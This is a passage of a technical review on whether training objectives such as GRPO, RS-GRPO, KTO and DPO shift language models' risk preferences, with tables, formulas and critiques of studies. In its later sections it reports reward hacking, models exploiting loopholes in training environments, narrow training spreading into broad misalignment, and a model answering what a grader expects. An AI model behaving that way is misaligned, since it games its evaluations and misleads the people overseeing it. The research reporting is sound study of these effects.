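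The researchers then trained five language models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks of competition problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The table gives average percentages over the six benchmarks for four of the training runs.

| Model and training problems | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
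|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Math12k | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by about four points on average, while pass@1 stayed level or rose by about two. The researchers tried $\eta$ values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 and recommend 2 as the best balance. One of the 7B models showed the trade-off that the formula predicts. About 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, and 1% did the reverse.

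Better mathematics scores are weak evidence that risk-seeking itself helps, because *RiskPO* (2025) trained models with a risk-averse objective and also outperformed GRPO on mathematics, programming and multimodal tasks. *RiskPO* argues that risk-averse updates help by preventing premature overconfidence, which is also an explanation based on exploration.

### Losses that resemble prospect theory

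Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare alignment losses with the value function that Kahneman and Tversky used for money. The outcome is a change in the probability of a response:

$$z=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The value of $z$ is about 0.69 if training has doubled a response's probability and about −0.69 if training has halved it. The reference point $z_0$ is an average of $z$ over other responses. A loss counts as "human-aware" if it passes the difference $z-z_0$ through a value function that never decreases. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and the clipped objective of PPO both meet this definition.

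They then designed a loss with this structure in mind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, and its value function is

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\kappa(z-z_0)\big) & \text{desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\kappa(z_0-z)\big) & \text{undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. For a desirable response, each further increase in probability above the reference point adds less value, and each further decrease below it hurts less, as in prospect theory. A larger $\kappa$ makes the curve flatten sooner. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ take the place of loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has none. It also leaves out probability weighting, since people never see the full distribution of what a model might write.

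The shape of the curve affects results. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with standard KTO, it scored 53.5% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 52.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When they replaced the curve with a straight line, a version they call risk-neutral, the scores fell to 42.0% and 6.1%. Removing only the reference point lowered each score by about four points.

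These gains may have a more ordinary explanation. KTO's value curve is flat for responses whose probabilities have already moved a long way, so those examples have almost no effect on the update. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this can protect training from mislabelled examples, which a straight line would not do. The value function is also meant to describe how a person judges the model's output, not how the model would judge a gamble.

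*Humanline*, by Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, adds the missing probability weighting. It proposes training on text drawn from the model's distribution as a person would perceive it, rather than from its actual distribution. It simulates this by comparing the ratio between each token's probabilities under the current and reference models with random thresholds, and rejecting some tokens on that basis. When the thresholds become fixed, the rule keeps only tokens whose ratios fall within a set range, as clipping does. The paper proves that the clipped part of the PPO and GRPO objectives is a special case of this procedure.

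Suppose the clipping threshold is 0.2, the usual value, and a token in a rewarded response had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it. Once the update has raised this above 12%, clipping stops the objective from pushing it higher. The rule uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, not probabilities mentioned in the text, such as a 10% chance of winning $100.

The paper's main experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, using either responses the model wrote during training or a fixed set of responses from other models. Training on the model's own responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on the fixed set. The researchers then modified DPO, KTO and GRPO by regularly updating the reference model and clipping the probability ratios before computing the loss. With these changes, training on the fixed set worked as well as training on the model's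 own responses. On mathematics, ordinary GRPO and a modified version that collected new responses 64 times less often both solved about 59% of test problems.

These results support the method more than the theory behind it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and clipping closed the rest of the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend from money to generated text. In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting simulation, mean-only GRPO produced accurate probabilities with or without clipping, so clipping did not distort the only kind of stated probability that has been tested directly.

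### Does the attitude carry over to choices?

None of the objectives above is defined over payoffs described in a prompt, unless the trainer uses those payoffs as rewards. A success rate is measured over many attempts at a problem and is not part of the model's input. A log-probability ratio compares two sets of parameters. A model could therefore be trained with an objective that penalizes spread in success rates and still accept a fair coin-flip bet half the time.

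There is also evidence that the same loss can produce quite different risk preferences. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used DPO throughout, but labelled the preferred lottery in each pair according to different utility functions. On a questionnaire, the model trained on the most risk-seeking function scored highest for willingness to take risks and lowest for perceived risk. The differences between models were largest for financial risks and fairly small for ethical, health, recreational and social ones. DPO's prospect-theoretic form was the same for every model, so the differences came from the training examples, as did the shift towards a chosen target in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. DPO's form might still add a smaller bias common to all the models, which this comparison would not reveal.

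*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence that a risk attitude can transfer from a training objective to a model. It trained a single model on conditional value at risk, an objective that focuses on the worst share of outcomes, with the size of that share as an input. The model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each risk level, and it could also be steered to levels left out of training. A risk attitude in the objective can therefore shape the rewards that a model's responses receive. However, the benchmarks scored the text the model wrote and did not include choices between lotteries.

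Transfer is most plausible when the training rewards are the payoffs themselves. A model trained with RS-GRPO on menus of gambles, with its winnings as the reward, should learn to take the flip over the sure $55, and at least some of that preference should carry over to similar menus. Training on mathematics gives much less reason to expect a change. RS-GRPO did make one model's answers to mathematics problems more varied, and if that effect spread to lotteries, the model might choose less consistently. A model that usually took the safe option would then gamble more often, and could look more risk-seeking even though it had only become less consistent.

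The evidence for transfer would be convincing if the certainty equivalent rose with $\eta$ among models trained on the same mathematics problems, with no lotteries in the training data and no change in decisiveness. Testing negative values of $\eta$ would be especially informative, because if risk-averse and risk-seeking training both moved the certainty equivalent in the same direction, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as practice at arithmetic, than the objective's risk attitude.

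## The view that rewards, data and tasks do most of the work

Ordinary training for the highest average reward can make a model cautious or bold if the reward is a curved function of the payoff, even without a special objective such as RS-GRPO. Training examples and the mix of tasks may also change risk preferences. On this view, rewards, examples and tasks explain most of any shift, and the choice between PPO, RLOO and GRPO matters little.

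### Curved rewards

Suppose the trainer gives a reward of $f(x)$ for winning $x$ dollars, and the model chooses between a sure amount $s$ and a gamble $X$. As before, let a single logit control the probability $p$ of gambling. The baseline cancels, so under RLOO or mean-only GRPO the expected change in the logit is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)]-f(s)\right)$$

Training makes the model more likely to choose the gamble exactly when the gamble's average reward is higher than the reward for the sure amount. If training succeeds, the model therefore maximizes expected utility on these menus, with the reward function as its utility function.

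With a square-root reward, the coin flip for $100 earns either 10 or 0, an average of 5. The sure $40 earns 6.3, so training favours it. Training would favour any sure amount above $25, because the square root of 25 is 5. The table compares this reward with others for the same choice.

| Reward for winning $x$ dollars | Sure $40 | Average for the flip | Sure amount at which training switches |
|---|---|---|---|
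| $x$ | 40 | 50 | $50 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 6.3 | 5 | $25 |
| $x$, capped at 60 | 40 | 30 | $30 |
| $x^2$ | 1,600 | 5,000 | $71 |
| 1 for at least $30, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | $30 |
| 1 for at least $90, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $90 |

The last two rows use the same kind of pass-or-fail reward with different pass marks. When the pass mark is low, the sure amount already passes, so gambling can only reduce the chance of passing. When it is high, only winning the gamble passes, so the model should gamble even when the sure offer is $89. A trainer could set either pass mark without thinking of it as a decision about risk.

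GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a curved reward function. In a mixed group of two, the update depends only on which reward is higher. Taking square roots does not change that, so the update is the same as with plain dollars. This is also true in larger groups if all the flips share one draw. The square root matters under GRPO only when a group contains at least three different rewards.

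### Guessing and abstaining

Rewards for answering questions can also encourage or discourage gambling. Suppose a model can answer or say that it does not know. It earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If its answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

$$q-c(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

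If wrong answers aren't penalized, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A model that always answers is therefore maximizing its reward, though a user who relies on its answers might call it reckless. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes setting the penalty according to the use, with 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. The model should then answer only when it is more than 50% confident for homework help and more than 99% confident for medical diagnosis.

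The penalty works like loss aversion. With $c=2$, the threshold is two thirds. An agent with a loss aversion of 2 and no curvature in its utility function needs the same chance of winning before it will stake $1 to win $1. Here, though, the extra weight on losses is in the reward, and a risk-neutral learner acquires it by maximizing its average reward.

A trainer can get the same result by rewarding abstention. Adding $c$ to all three rewards and dividing by $1+c$ gives 1 for a correct answer, $c/(1+c)$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the abstention reward equals the confidence threshold for answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers across several models and datasets. Moderate values greatly reduced wrong answers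 without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

*TruthRL* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that the reward matters when the algorithm stays the same. It trained models using GRPO with two different rewards. With a two-valued reward that scored abstaining no higher than a wrong answer, the models quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, they continued to abstain on a meaningful share of questions.

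However, trained models do not always follow the threshold. *KARL* (2026) describes models that collapse into abstaining under the same fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. It attributes the collapse to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Such groups are common on hard questions. If four of eight responses abstain and the other four each have a 10% chance of being right, all four answers are wrong 66% of the time, and every abstention then gets a positive advantage.

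Abstaining is the better choice at 10%, but a model that stops trying may also stop improving. Once all the responses in a group abstain, their rewards are equal, so the group provides no reward signal for trying again. This resembles the hot stove effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) adds that the penalty for moving away from the starting model can also vanish, though it might otherwise pull the model back.

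The division by the standard deviation matters here too. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it attempts a question, so that all the attempts in a group are right or all are wrong. If a share $a$ of the group attempts an answer, the average advantage of an attempt under GRPO is

$$(2q-1)\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}$$

The penalty has disappeared, so GRPO favours answering above 50% confidence whether that penalty was 1 or 100. Mean-only GRPO keeps the intended threshold, which is 99% for a penalty of 100. *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, for which both methods give a threshold of 50%. If the attempts differ, a group can contain all three rewards, and the size of the penalty matters again.

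*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also points out that training with a fixed penalty produces only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a separate model for each penalty. In all of this work, the gamble is on the model's own knowledge, so a model may abstain more because it has become less confident, even if it would take the same risks at known odds. Lotteries with stated odds can separate a change in confidence from a change in risk preference.

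### Examples of cautious choices

Training data can change risk preferences without any reward. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, as an agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 would. They then tested the model on gambles with astronomically large stakes, in which the safe option represented cooperating with people and the risky option represented rebelling.

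Before training, the model took the safe option about 2% of the time. The rate rose to 52% with DPO and about 70% with supervised fine-tuning. It was also about 70% with "tie training", a version of supervised fine-tuning that includes questions whose best options are exactly tied. Steering the model's activations produced a rate of 39%. The effects were similar in two other sizes of Qwen3, a Gemma model and a Llama model.

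The gap between 70% and 52% may reflect differences in the amount and form of the data as well as the training method. In the recipes Dhoot and colleagues describe, supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers, while DPO used 600 pairs that contrasted the target answer with the one that maximizes expected value.

It is also unclear how much of the target utility function a model needs to learn to do well at high stakes. In one item, the first option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The second option's expected value is almost fifty times as high, but the target agent picks the first because losing $70,000 is so bad under its utility function that only the chance of losing matters. A model could give the right answer just by picking the option less likely to lose,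 so the researchers also test models on gambles that only an excessively cautious agent would refuse.

Dhoot and colleagues aimed at the same utility function but described it as part of the model's character. Their method resembles reinforcement learning in that the model learns from responses it writes itself, but no step compares the rewards of several responses to one prompt.

The experiment compared twelve versions of the character description. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures for decisions involving the model's resources. Adding worked examples of gambles usually made the training less effective. The amount of training mattered more than most of these details. The two Gemma models barely changed over the first few million tokens and then became much more risk-averse, while the two Qwen models improved early and levelled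 off. Stopping early would have wrongly suggested that the Qwen models were easier to change.

The format of the test also changed the ranking of the methods. Dhoot and colleagues removed familiar features of the menus, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". On the Qwen models, the best character-trained versions then chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus. On the Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. When asked to divide a budget freely, menu-trained models often answered in the format of their training and put the whole budget into the gamble, so their caution depended partly on the menu format.

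The character training also had side effects. Gemma-4-31B became too cautious on every gamble close to the target agent's point of indifference. All four models developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards. Power-seeking changed modestly, and survival instinct rose in some models and fell in others. Scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the results.

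### Data about something else

The training examples in those studies were about risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) claims that examples of good behaviour in general make a model more cautious with money. The researchers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on about 60 question-and-answer pairs for each of three qualities, namely harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They also trained a version on all 178 pairs. Every version used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning.

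They then gave every version several investment tasks, 100 times each. In the first, the model chose how much of $10 to put into a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral agent would invest all $10. In the second, the model chose among six options, from a sure $28 (scored 1) to a coin flip between $2 and $70 (scored 6). In the third, it divided money between a stock index fund and a government bond, and putting everything in the fund scored 10.

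| Version | Dollars bet, out of 10 | Option chosen, 1 to 6 | Amount in the fund, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three qualities was the most cautious in the first and third tasks and tied for most cautious in the second. The versions trained on a single quality were less consistent. Training for helpfulness or honesty made the model put more money in the index fund, although both versions described themselves as risk-averse every time Ouyang and colleagues asked.

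Some of the caution may not reflect a risk preference. The combined version bet nothing in the first task, even when the prompt told it to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the second task, both it and the version trained for honesty chose the second option, labelled B, every time under all three instructions. A model that had only learned to answer B would score the same. The combined version's accuracy on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the fine-tuning changed more than its attitude to risk. Fine-tuning a copy on the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the effect comes from the ethical content.

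Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. Across these four and Mistral, a 10-percentage-point increase in accuracy on the ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the task. The regressions use more than 2,000 answers per task, but from only five pairs of models. Mistral had the largest gain in ethical accuracy and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, while GPT-4o hardly changed on either measure.

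The study also surveyed 50 models without fine-tuning them and found that their willingness to take risks varied widely. In the fund task, models that invested more than others at the original stakes also tended to invest more when the stakes were 10 or 100 times as large. More cautious models ranked somewhat higher on a public safety leaderboard, but in the two comparisons the paper highlights, the caution ranking explained only 8% to 9% of the variation in the safety ranking. Models differ in size, data and training method, so this correlation cannot show which of these made some of them cautious.

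In a more practical test, the Mistral versions read company earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.124 before fine-tuning and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this drop as excessive caution. But the answer "no information is provided" also scored zero, so the model may have been declining to predict rather than predicting little growth.

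### Reinforcement learning on human choices

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, came closer to comparing algorithms on the same data about risk. Their data set contains about 14,500 choices between gambles, with the share of people who picked each option. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to predict these shares with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with a version of it that learns only from the numbers that record people's choices, and with reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO with groups of 12). In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote out its reasoning before predicting, and its main reward was 1 minus the gap between its prediction and the true share.

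The three methods predicted human choices on new problems about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0144, 0.0155 and 0.0148 and no significant differences between them. The untrained model's error was 0.0694. The similar results support the view that the data matter more than the algorithm, but the comparison was not tightly controlled because the methods also differed in learning rate, number of passes through the data and use of written reasoning.

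What the model learned through reinforcement learning depended on the data. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximizer, the model's reasoning focused on calculating and comparing expected values. When they used artificial data in which people prefer gambles with fewer possible outcomes, the reward rose towards 0.97 out of 1, and the reasoning mentioned complexity more often. With random data, the model predicted 50% for everything and its reasoning became gibberish.

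Training largely changed the model's written reasoning. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it continued from the trained model's reasoning. When the trained model continued from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695, about the same as the untrained model's original error.

Two other results suggest that the algorithm matters. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the error was 0.0526 after reinforcement learning but only about 0.016 after either kind of supervised training. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues first trained the Qwen model with the original GRPO, the model ended up predicting 50% for every problem. Alternative rewards did not help, including one based on squared error and one that added a bonus for varied predictions. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards solved the problem. They suspect that the division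 gave too much weight to problems on which the rewards in a group barely differed.

This study comes closest to testing whether group-relative training changes risk preferences, but it prompted the model to act as a psychologist and estimate what other people would choose, so it did not measure the model's own preferences. A model can become very good at predicting that most people will refuse a gamble and still accept that gamble when offered it.

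### Training tasks and habits that spread

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely includes lotteries, so a change in lottery choices would usually have to spread from other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, found that a change in social preferences spread this way. They used reinforcement learning to maximize a model's payoff in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

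They then tested the model on tasks outside its training, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. The model had become consistently more selfish. The training game rewarded exploiting a partner, and the model carried that behavior over to situations with different rules. Risk preferences might spread in a similar way if the training tasks repeatedly rewarded gambling or caution, but these tests measured selfishness.

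Habits from narrow training do not always spread widely. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on insecure code made models give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on a model that learned through reinforcement learning alone to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. The model sometimes found new exploits in new tasks, but showed little change beyond seeking success where it was fairly easy to get.

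A task's environment can matter as well as its reward. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit loopholes in their training environments, such as hidden correlations. This can happen even when the developer designs the reward correctly. To know what a task teaches about risk, a trainer therefore has to look at which strategies succeed in practice.

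Seeking reward itself is one strategy that could spread from training to other tasks. If a model treats a lottery question as a test, it may give the answer a grader seems likely to mark as correct, which could well be the option with the higher expected value. Its choices would then look more risk-neutral, even though no training task involved a lottery.

The variety of tasks may matter too. When errors carry no penalty, guessing can raise the score in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a model trained on all three has more chances to learn guessing as a general habit. Two models trained with the same algorithm could therefore develop different habits because one was trained on a wider range of tasks. These are conjectures, and testing them would require measuring models' lottery choices after training on different mixes of tasks.

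### Can risk preferences move, or does ordinary training move them?

Together, these findings show that risk preferences and related traits can change, but they leave room to doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning changes risk preferences. Zhang and colleagues and Dhoot and colleagues set out to make their models risk-averse, and neither used group-relative rewards. Ouyang and colleagues used no reinforcement learning at all. The studies that did use it measured abstention, predictions about people, selfishness or the exploitation of flaws in tasks.

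There is also a mathematical reason to expect standard training on problems with right and wrong answers to have less effect on risk preferences. When the only rewards are 1 and 0, replacing them with $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ can change their level and the gap between them but cannot make the reward concave or convex, because curvature requires at least three points. Taking the square root, for example, leaves both rewards unchanged. The trainer has to add a third outcome, such as abstention or partial credit, before the reward can favour a safe intermediate outcome over a gamble between the extremes.

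A defender of the view could answer that real tasks often have a third outcome, even if the reward ignores it. A model can nearly always decline to answer, and a reward that counts declining as failure teaches it to guess. Ordinary training could plausibly make models bolder in this way, but the effect should be more guessing when failing is no worse than declining. Failing is worse than declining when a lottery has a stated loss or the alternative is a sure payment, and a model that had learned only to maximize its average reward would take that into account.

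The claim that rewards, data and tasks matter more than the algorithm is even harder to defend. Testing it requires an experiment that varies all of them and compares the sizes of the effects. With the reward and data fixed, adding the division to mean-only GRPO made the calibration error in Bereket and Leskovec's biology task about eight times as large. *TruthRL* kept the algorithm fixed and found that whether the model kept abstaining depended on the reward. Both effects are large, and how much of the change is due to the reward depends on the algorithm. In the abstention example with identical answers, increasing the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the threshold from 50% to 99% under mean-only GRPO but leaves it unchanged under GRPO.

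## The view that an apparent shift is not a change of preference

A sceptic would reply to the arguments so far that a change in a model's choices need not be a change in its preferences, because reinforcement learning mainly makes models better at tasks. A model that calculates more accurately, answers more decisively or follows the answer format more reliably will choose differently between lotteries, even if it values the payoffs as before.

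### How decisiveness can look like risk aversion

Suppose a risk-neutral model follows the standard choice model, and training raises its decisiveness $\beta$ from 1 to 10. When the safe option is better by 0.2, its probability of gambling falls from 45% to 12%:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.2}}\approx0.45,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{2}}\approx0.12$$

When the safe option is worse by 0.2, the probability of choosing the risky option rises from 55% to 88%. The overall share of risky choices therefore depends on how many lotteries of each kind the test contains.

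| Lotteries in which the safe option is better | Risky choices, $\beta=1$ | Risky choices, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 12% |
| Three quarters | 48% | 31% |
| Half | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 52% | 69% |
| None | 55% | 88% |

The model is risk-neutral throughout, but an experimenter who used the second row would conclude that training made it risk-averse, and one who used the fourth would conclude that training made it risk-seeking.

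The same change can occur without training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* sets out an equivalence in which the sampling temperature divides every logit, so lowering it from 1 to 0.1 makes single-letter choices ten times as decisive. The effect is less consistent in actual models. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) found that GPT-4o's choices tracked expected utility less closely at higher temperatures in two tasks, but detected no such decline for Claude in either.

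Giving the options equal expected value removes the apparent shift only if the model is risk-neutral. A mildly risk-averse model might still value the safe option 0.2 more. Its share of risky choices would then fall from 45% to 12% as it became more decisive, even though its risk aversion stayed the same. Its certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it switches between the options, would not change, which makes it a better measure than the share of risky choices.

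Following the answer format better can have a similar effect. A model that picks one of two letters at random in half of trials, and always takes the safe option in the rest, will choose the safe option 75% of the time. If training stops the random answers, that figure rises to 100%.

A shift caused by better calculation may or may not involve a change of preference. A model that judges a gamble by its most likely outcome will choose a sure $0.90 over a 10% chance of $10. Once it can work out that the gamble is worth $1 on average, it may take the gamble instead. But a risk-averse agent can calculate the same average and still refuse. Better arithmetic makes a model more risk-neutral only if the model was already trying to maximize its average winnings or has started to do so, and starting to do so is a change of preference.

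*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that partly fit the sceptic's account. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each completed a task 30 times, with 90 choices between a sure number of points and a 50/50 gamble. From GPT-4 onwards, each version gambled more than the one before. Decisiveness also rose with each version, while the fitted curvature of the value function did not change significantly. However, loss aversion fell, and GPT-4.1 had the strongest tendency to gamble for gains regardless of the amounts at stake, so greater decisiveness doesn't explain the whole trend. The four models also differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

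Decisiveness and risk preference can vary independently. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that Claude and DeepSeek models were both strongly risk-seeking, but DeepSeek's choices were highly consistent while Claude's varied more.

### Loss aversion or decisiveness?

Lotteries that contain only losses reveal only the product of decisiveness and loss aversion, as Ge and colleagues pointed out. For a sure loss of $s$ against a gamble with possible losses $x_i$, with the reference point at zero, the choice depends on

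$$\beta\,(V_{\text{gamble}}-V_{\text{sure}})=\beta\lambda\Big(s^{\alpha}-\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{\alpha}\Big)$$

Suppose a model must choose between losing $4 for certain and flipping a coin to lose either $10 or nothing. With no curvature or probability distortion, a model with decisiveness $\beta=0.5$ and loss aversion $\lambda=2$ flips the coin 27% of the time. So does a model with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=1$, which has no loss aversion. If training doubled a model's $\beta$ but the experimenter assumed that $\beta$ was fixed, the estimate of $\lambda$ would double.

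Adding gain-only lotteries gives an estimate of $\beta$, but it separates the two parameters only if the model is equally decisive about gains and losses. Ge and colleagues use the ratio of decisiveness for losses to decisiveness for gains as a proxy for loss aversion. A ratio above 1 could mean that the model gives losses more weight or that it compares them more consistently.

Mixed gambles solve the problem because $\lambda$ multiplies the loss but not the gain. If the same two models are offered a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10, the flip is worth −2.5 to the loss-averse model, which accepts 22% of the time, and +2.5 to the other, which accepts 92% of the time. Using mixed gambles, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* estimated loss aversion from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to about 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick. The estimates scatter around 1, far below the human benchmark,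 so many models may have little loss aversion for training to remove.

### What the utility fits can and cannot show

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* is the most extensive attempt to fit utility functions to models at different stages of training. Each lottery in the study had two positive payoffs, an expected value between $100 and $1,000, and a 20% to 80% chance of the larger payoff. Because no lottery included a loss, the researchers could not measure loss aversion. They tried linear, power and quadratic utility, constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion, and two more flexible families that let risk aversion vary with the payoff. They also tried a prospect-theory value function, a three-part curve that is risk-seeking only for middling payoffs, and Epstein–Zin utility, which economists use for choices over time.

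The table gives the best result for each model on lotteries with different expected values. The middle column comes mostly from the developers' own reports.

| Model | Training after the base model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 82.7% |
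| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Extra training on mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 60.1% |

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* concludes that instruction-tuned models behave much as standard utility theory describes, while pre-trained and "RLHF-aligned" models deviate more. The label "RLHF-aligned" seems to refer mainly to a distilled DeepSeek model, and it is wrong. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers made the distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning stage. They started this one from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Its teacher did undergo reinforcement learning, so the distilled model may have picked up some of the effects by imitation, but its deviation from utility theory is not evidence of what reinforcement learning does directly.

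The only model in the table that received group-relative training (GRPO) is the Qwen2.5-7B model labeled "instruction-tuned." The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO with eight responses per query. Llama's instruction-tuned model went through the first two stages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The comparison between the two Qwen2.5-7B models is therefore the only one that includes any effect of GRPO, but it also includes any effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

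The data for that comparison also probably contain a copying error. For six of the seven utility functions with detailed results, the base and instruction-tuned Qwen models have identical accuracies to two decimal places. Their fitted decisiveness, along with its standard deviation and interval, is identical to three. Two different models would be very unlikely to match this closely.

Low accuracy does not show that a model lacks a stable utility function, either. Even an experimenter who knows the exact preferences of the risk-neutral chooser in the first example can predict its choice correctly at most 55% of the time when $\beta=1$, and 88% of the time when $\beta=10$. Training that only made a model more decisive would therefore make it look much more like an agent with a utility function.

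The answer format may have hurt the DeepSeek model in particular. The researchers capped answers at 50 tokens, retried up to five times when they found no valid choice, and excluded the question if the retries failed. Models trained to reason at length can reach such a cap before answering, and the researchers report that reasoning models often got stuck reasoning without giving a final answer.

There is also a more technical reason for caution. Epstein–Zin utility predicted 93.9% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while constant relative risk aversion predicted only 55.8%. This looks like a discovery about the model's tastes. But for a single lottery, and with the parameters fitted to this model, the Epstein–Zin formula is almost exactly proportional to the certainty equivalent under constant relative risk aversion:

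$$U\propto\Big(\sum_i p_i\,x_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},\qquad \alpha\approx3.53$$

With the same $\alpha$, both functions rank every pair of lotteries in the same order. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from how the fit turns values into choices, or from how it searches for parameters. One of the study's sample menus offers a choice between a lottery with equal chances of $100 and $200 and a lottery with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. Their certainty equivalents differ by about $3.30, but their utilities differ by about 0.00000013. To describe the same choices, the model that uses utilities would need a decisiveness more than 20 million times as large. The study's prior, its starting assumption about each parameter, put about 95% of the probability on values below 4.

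### Unstable estimates when probabilities are in words

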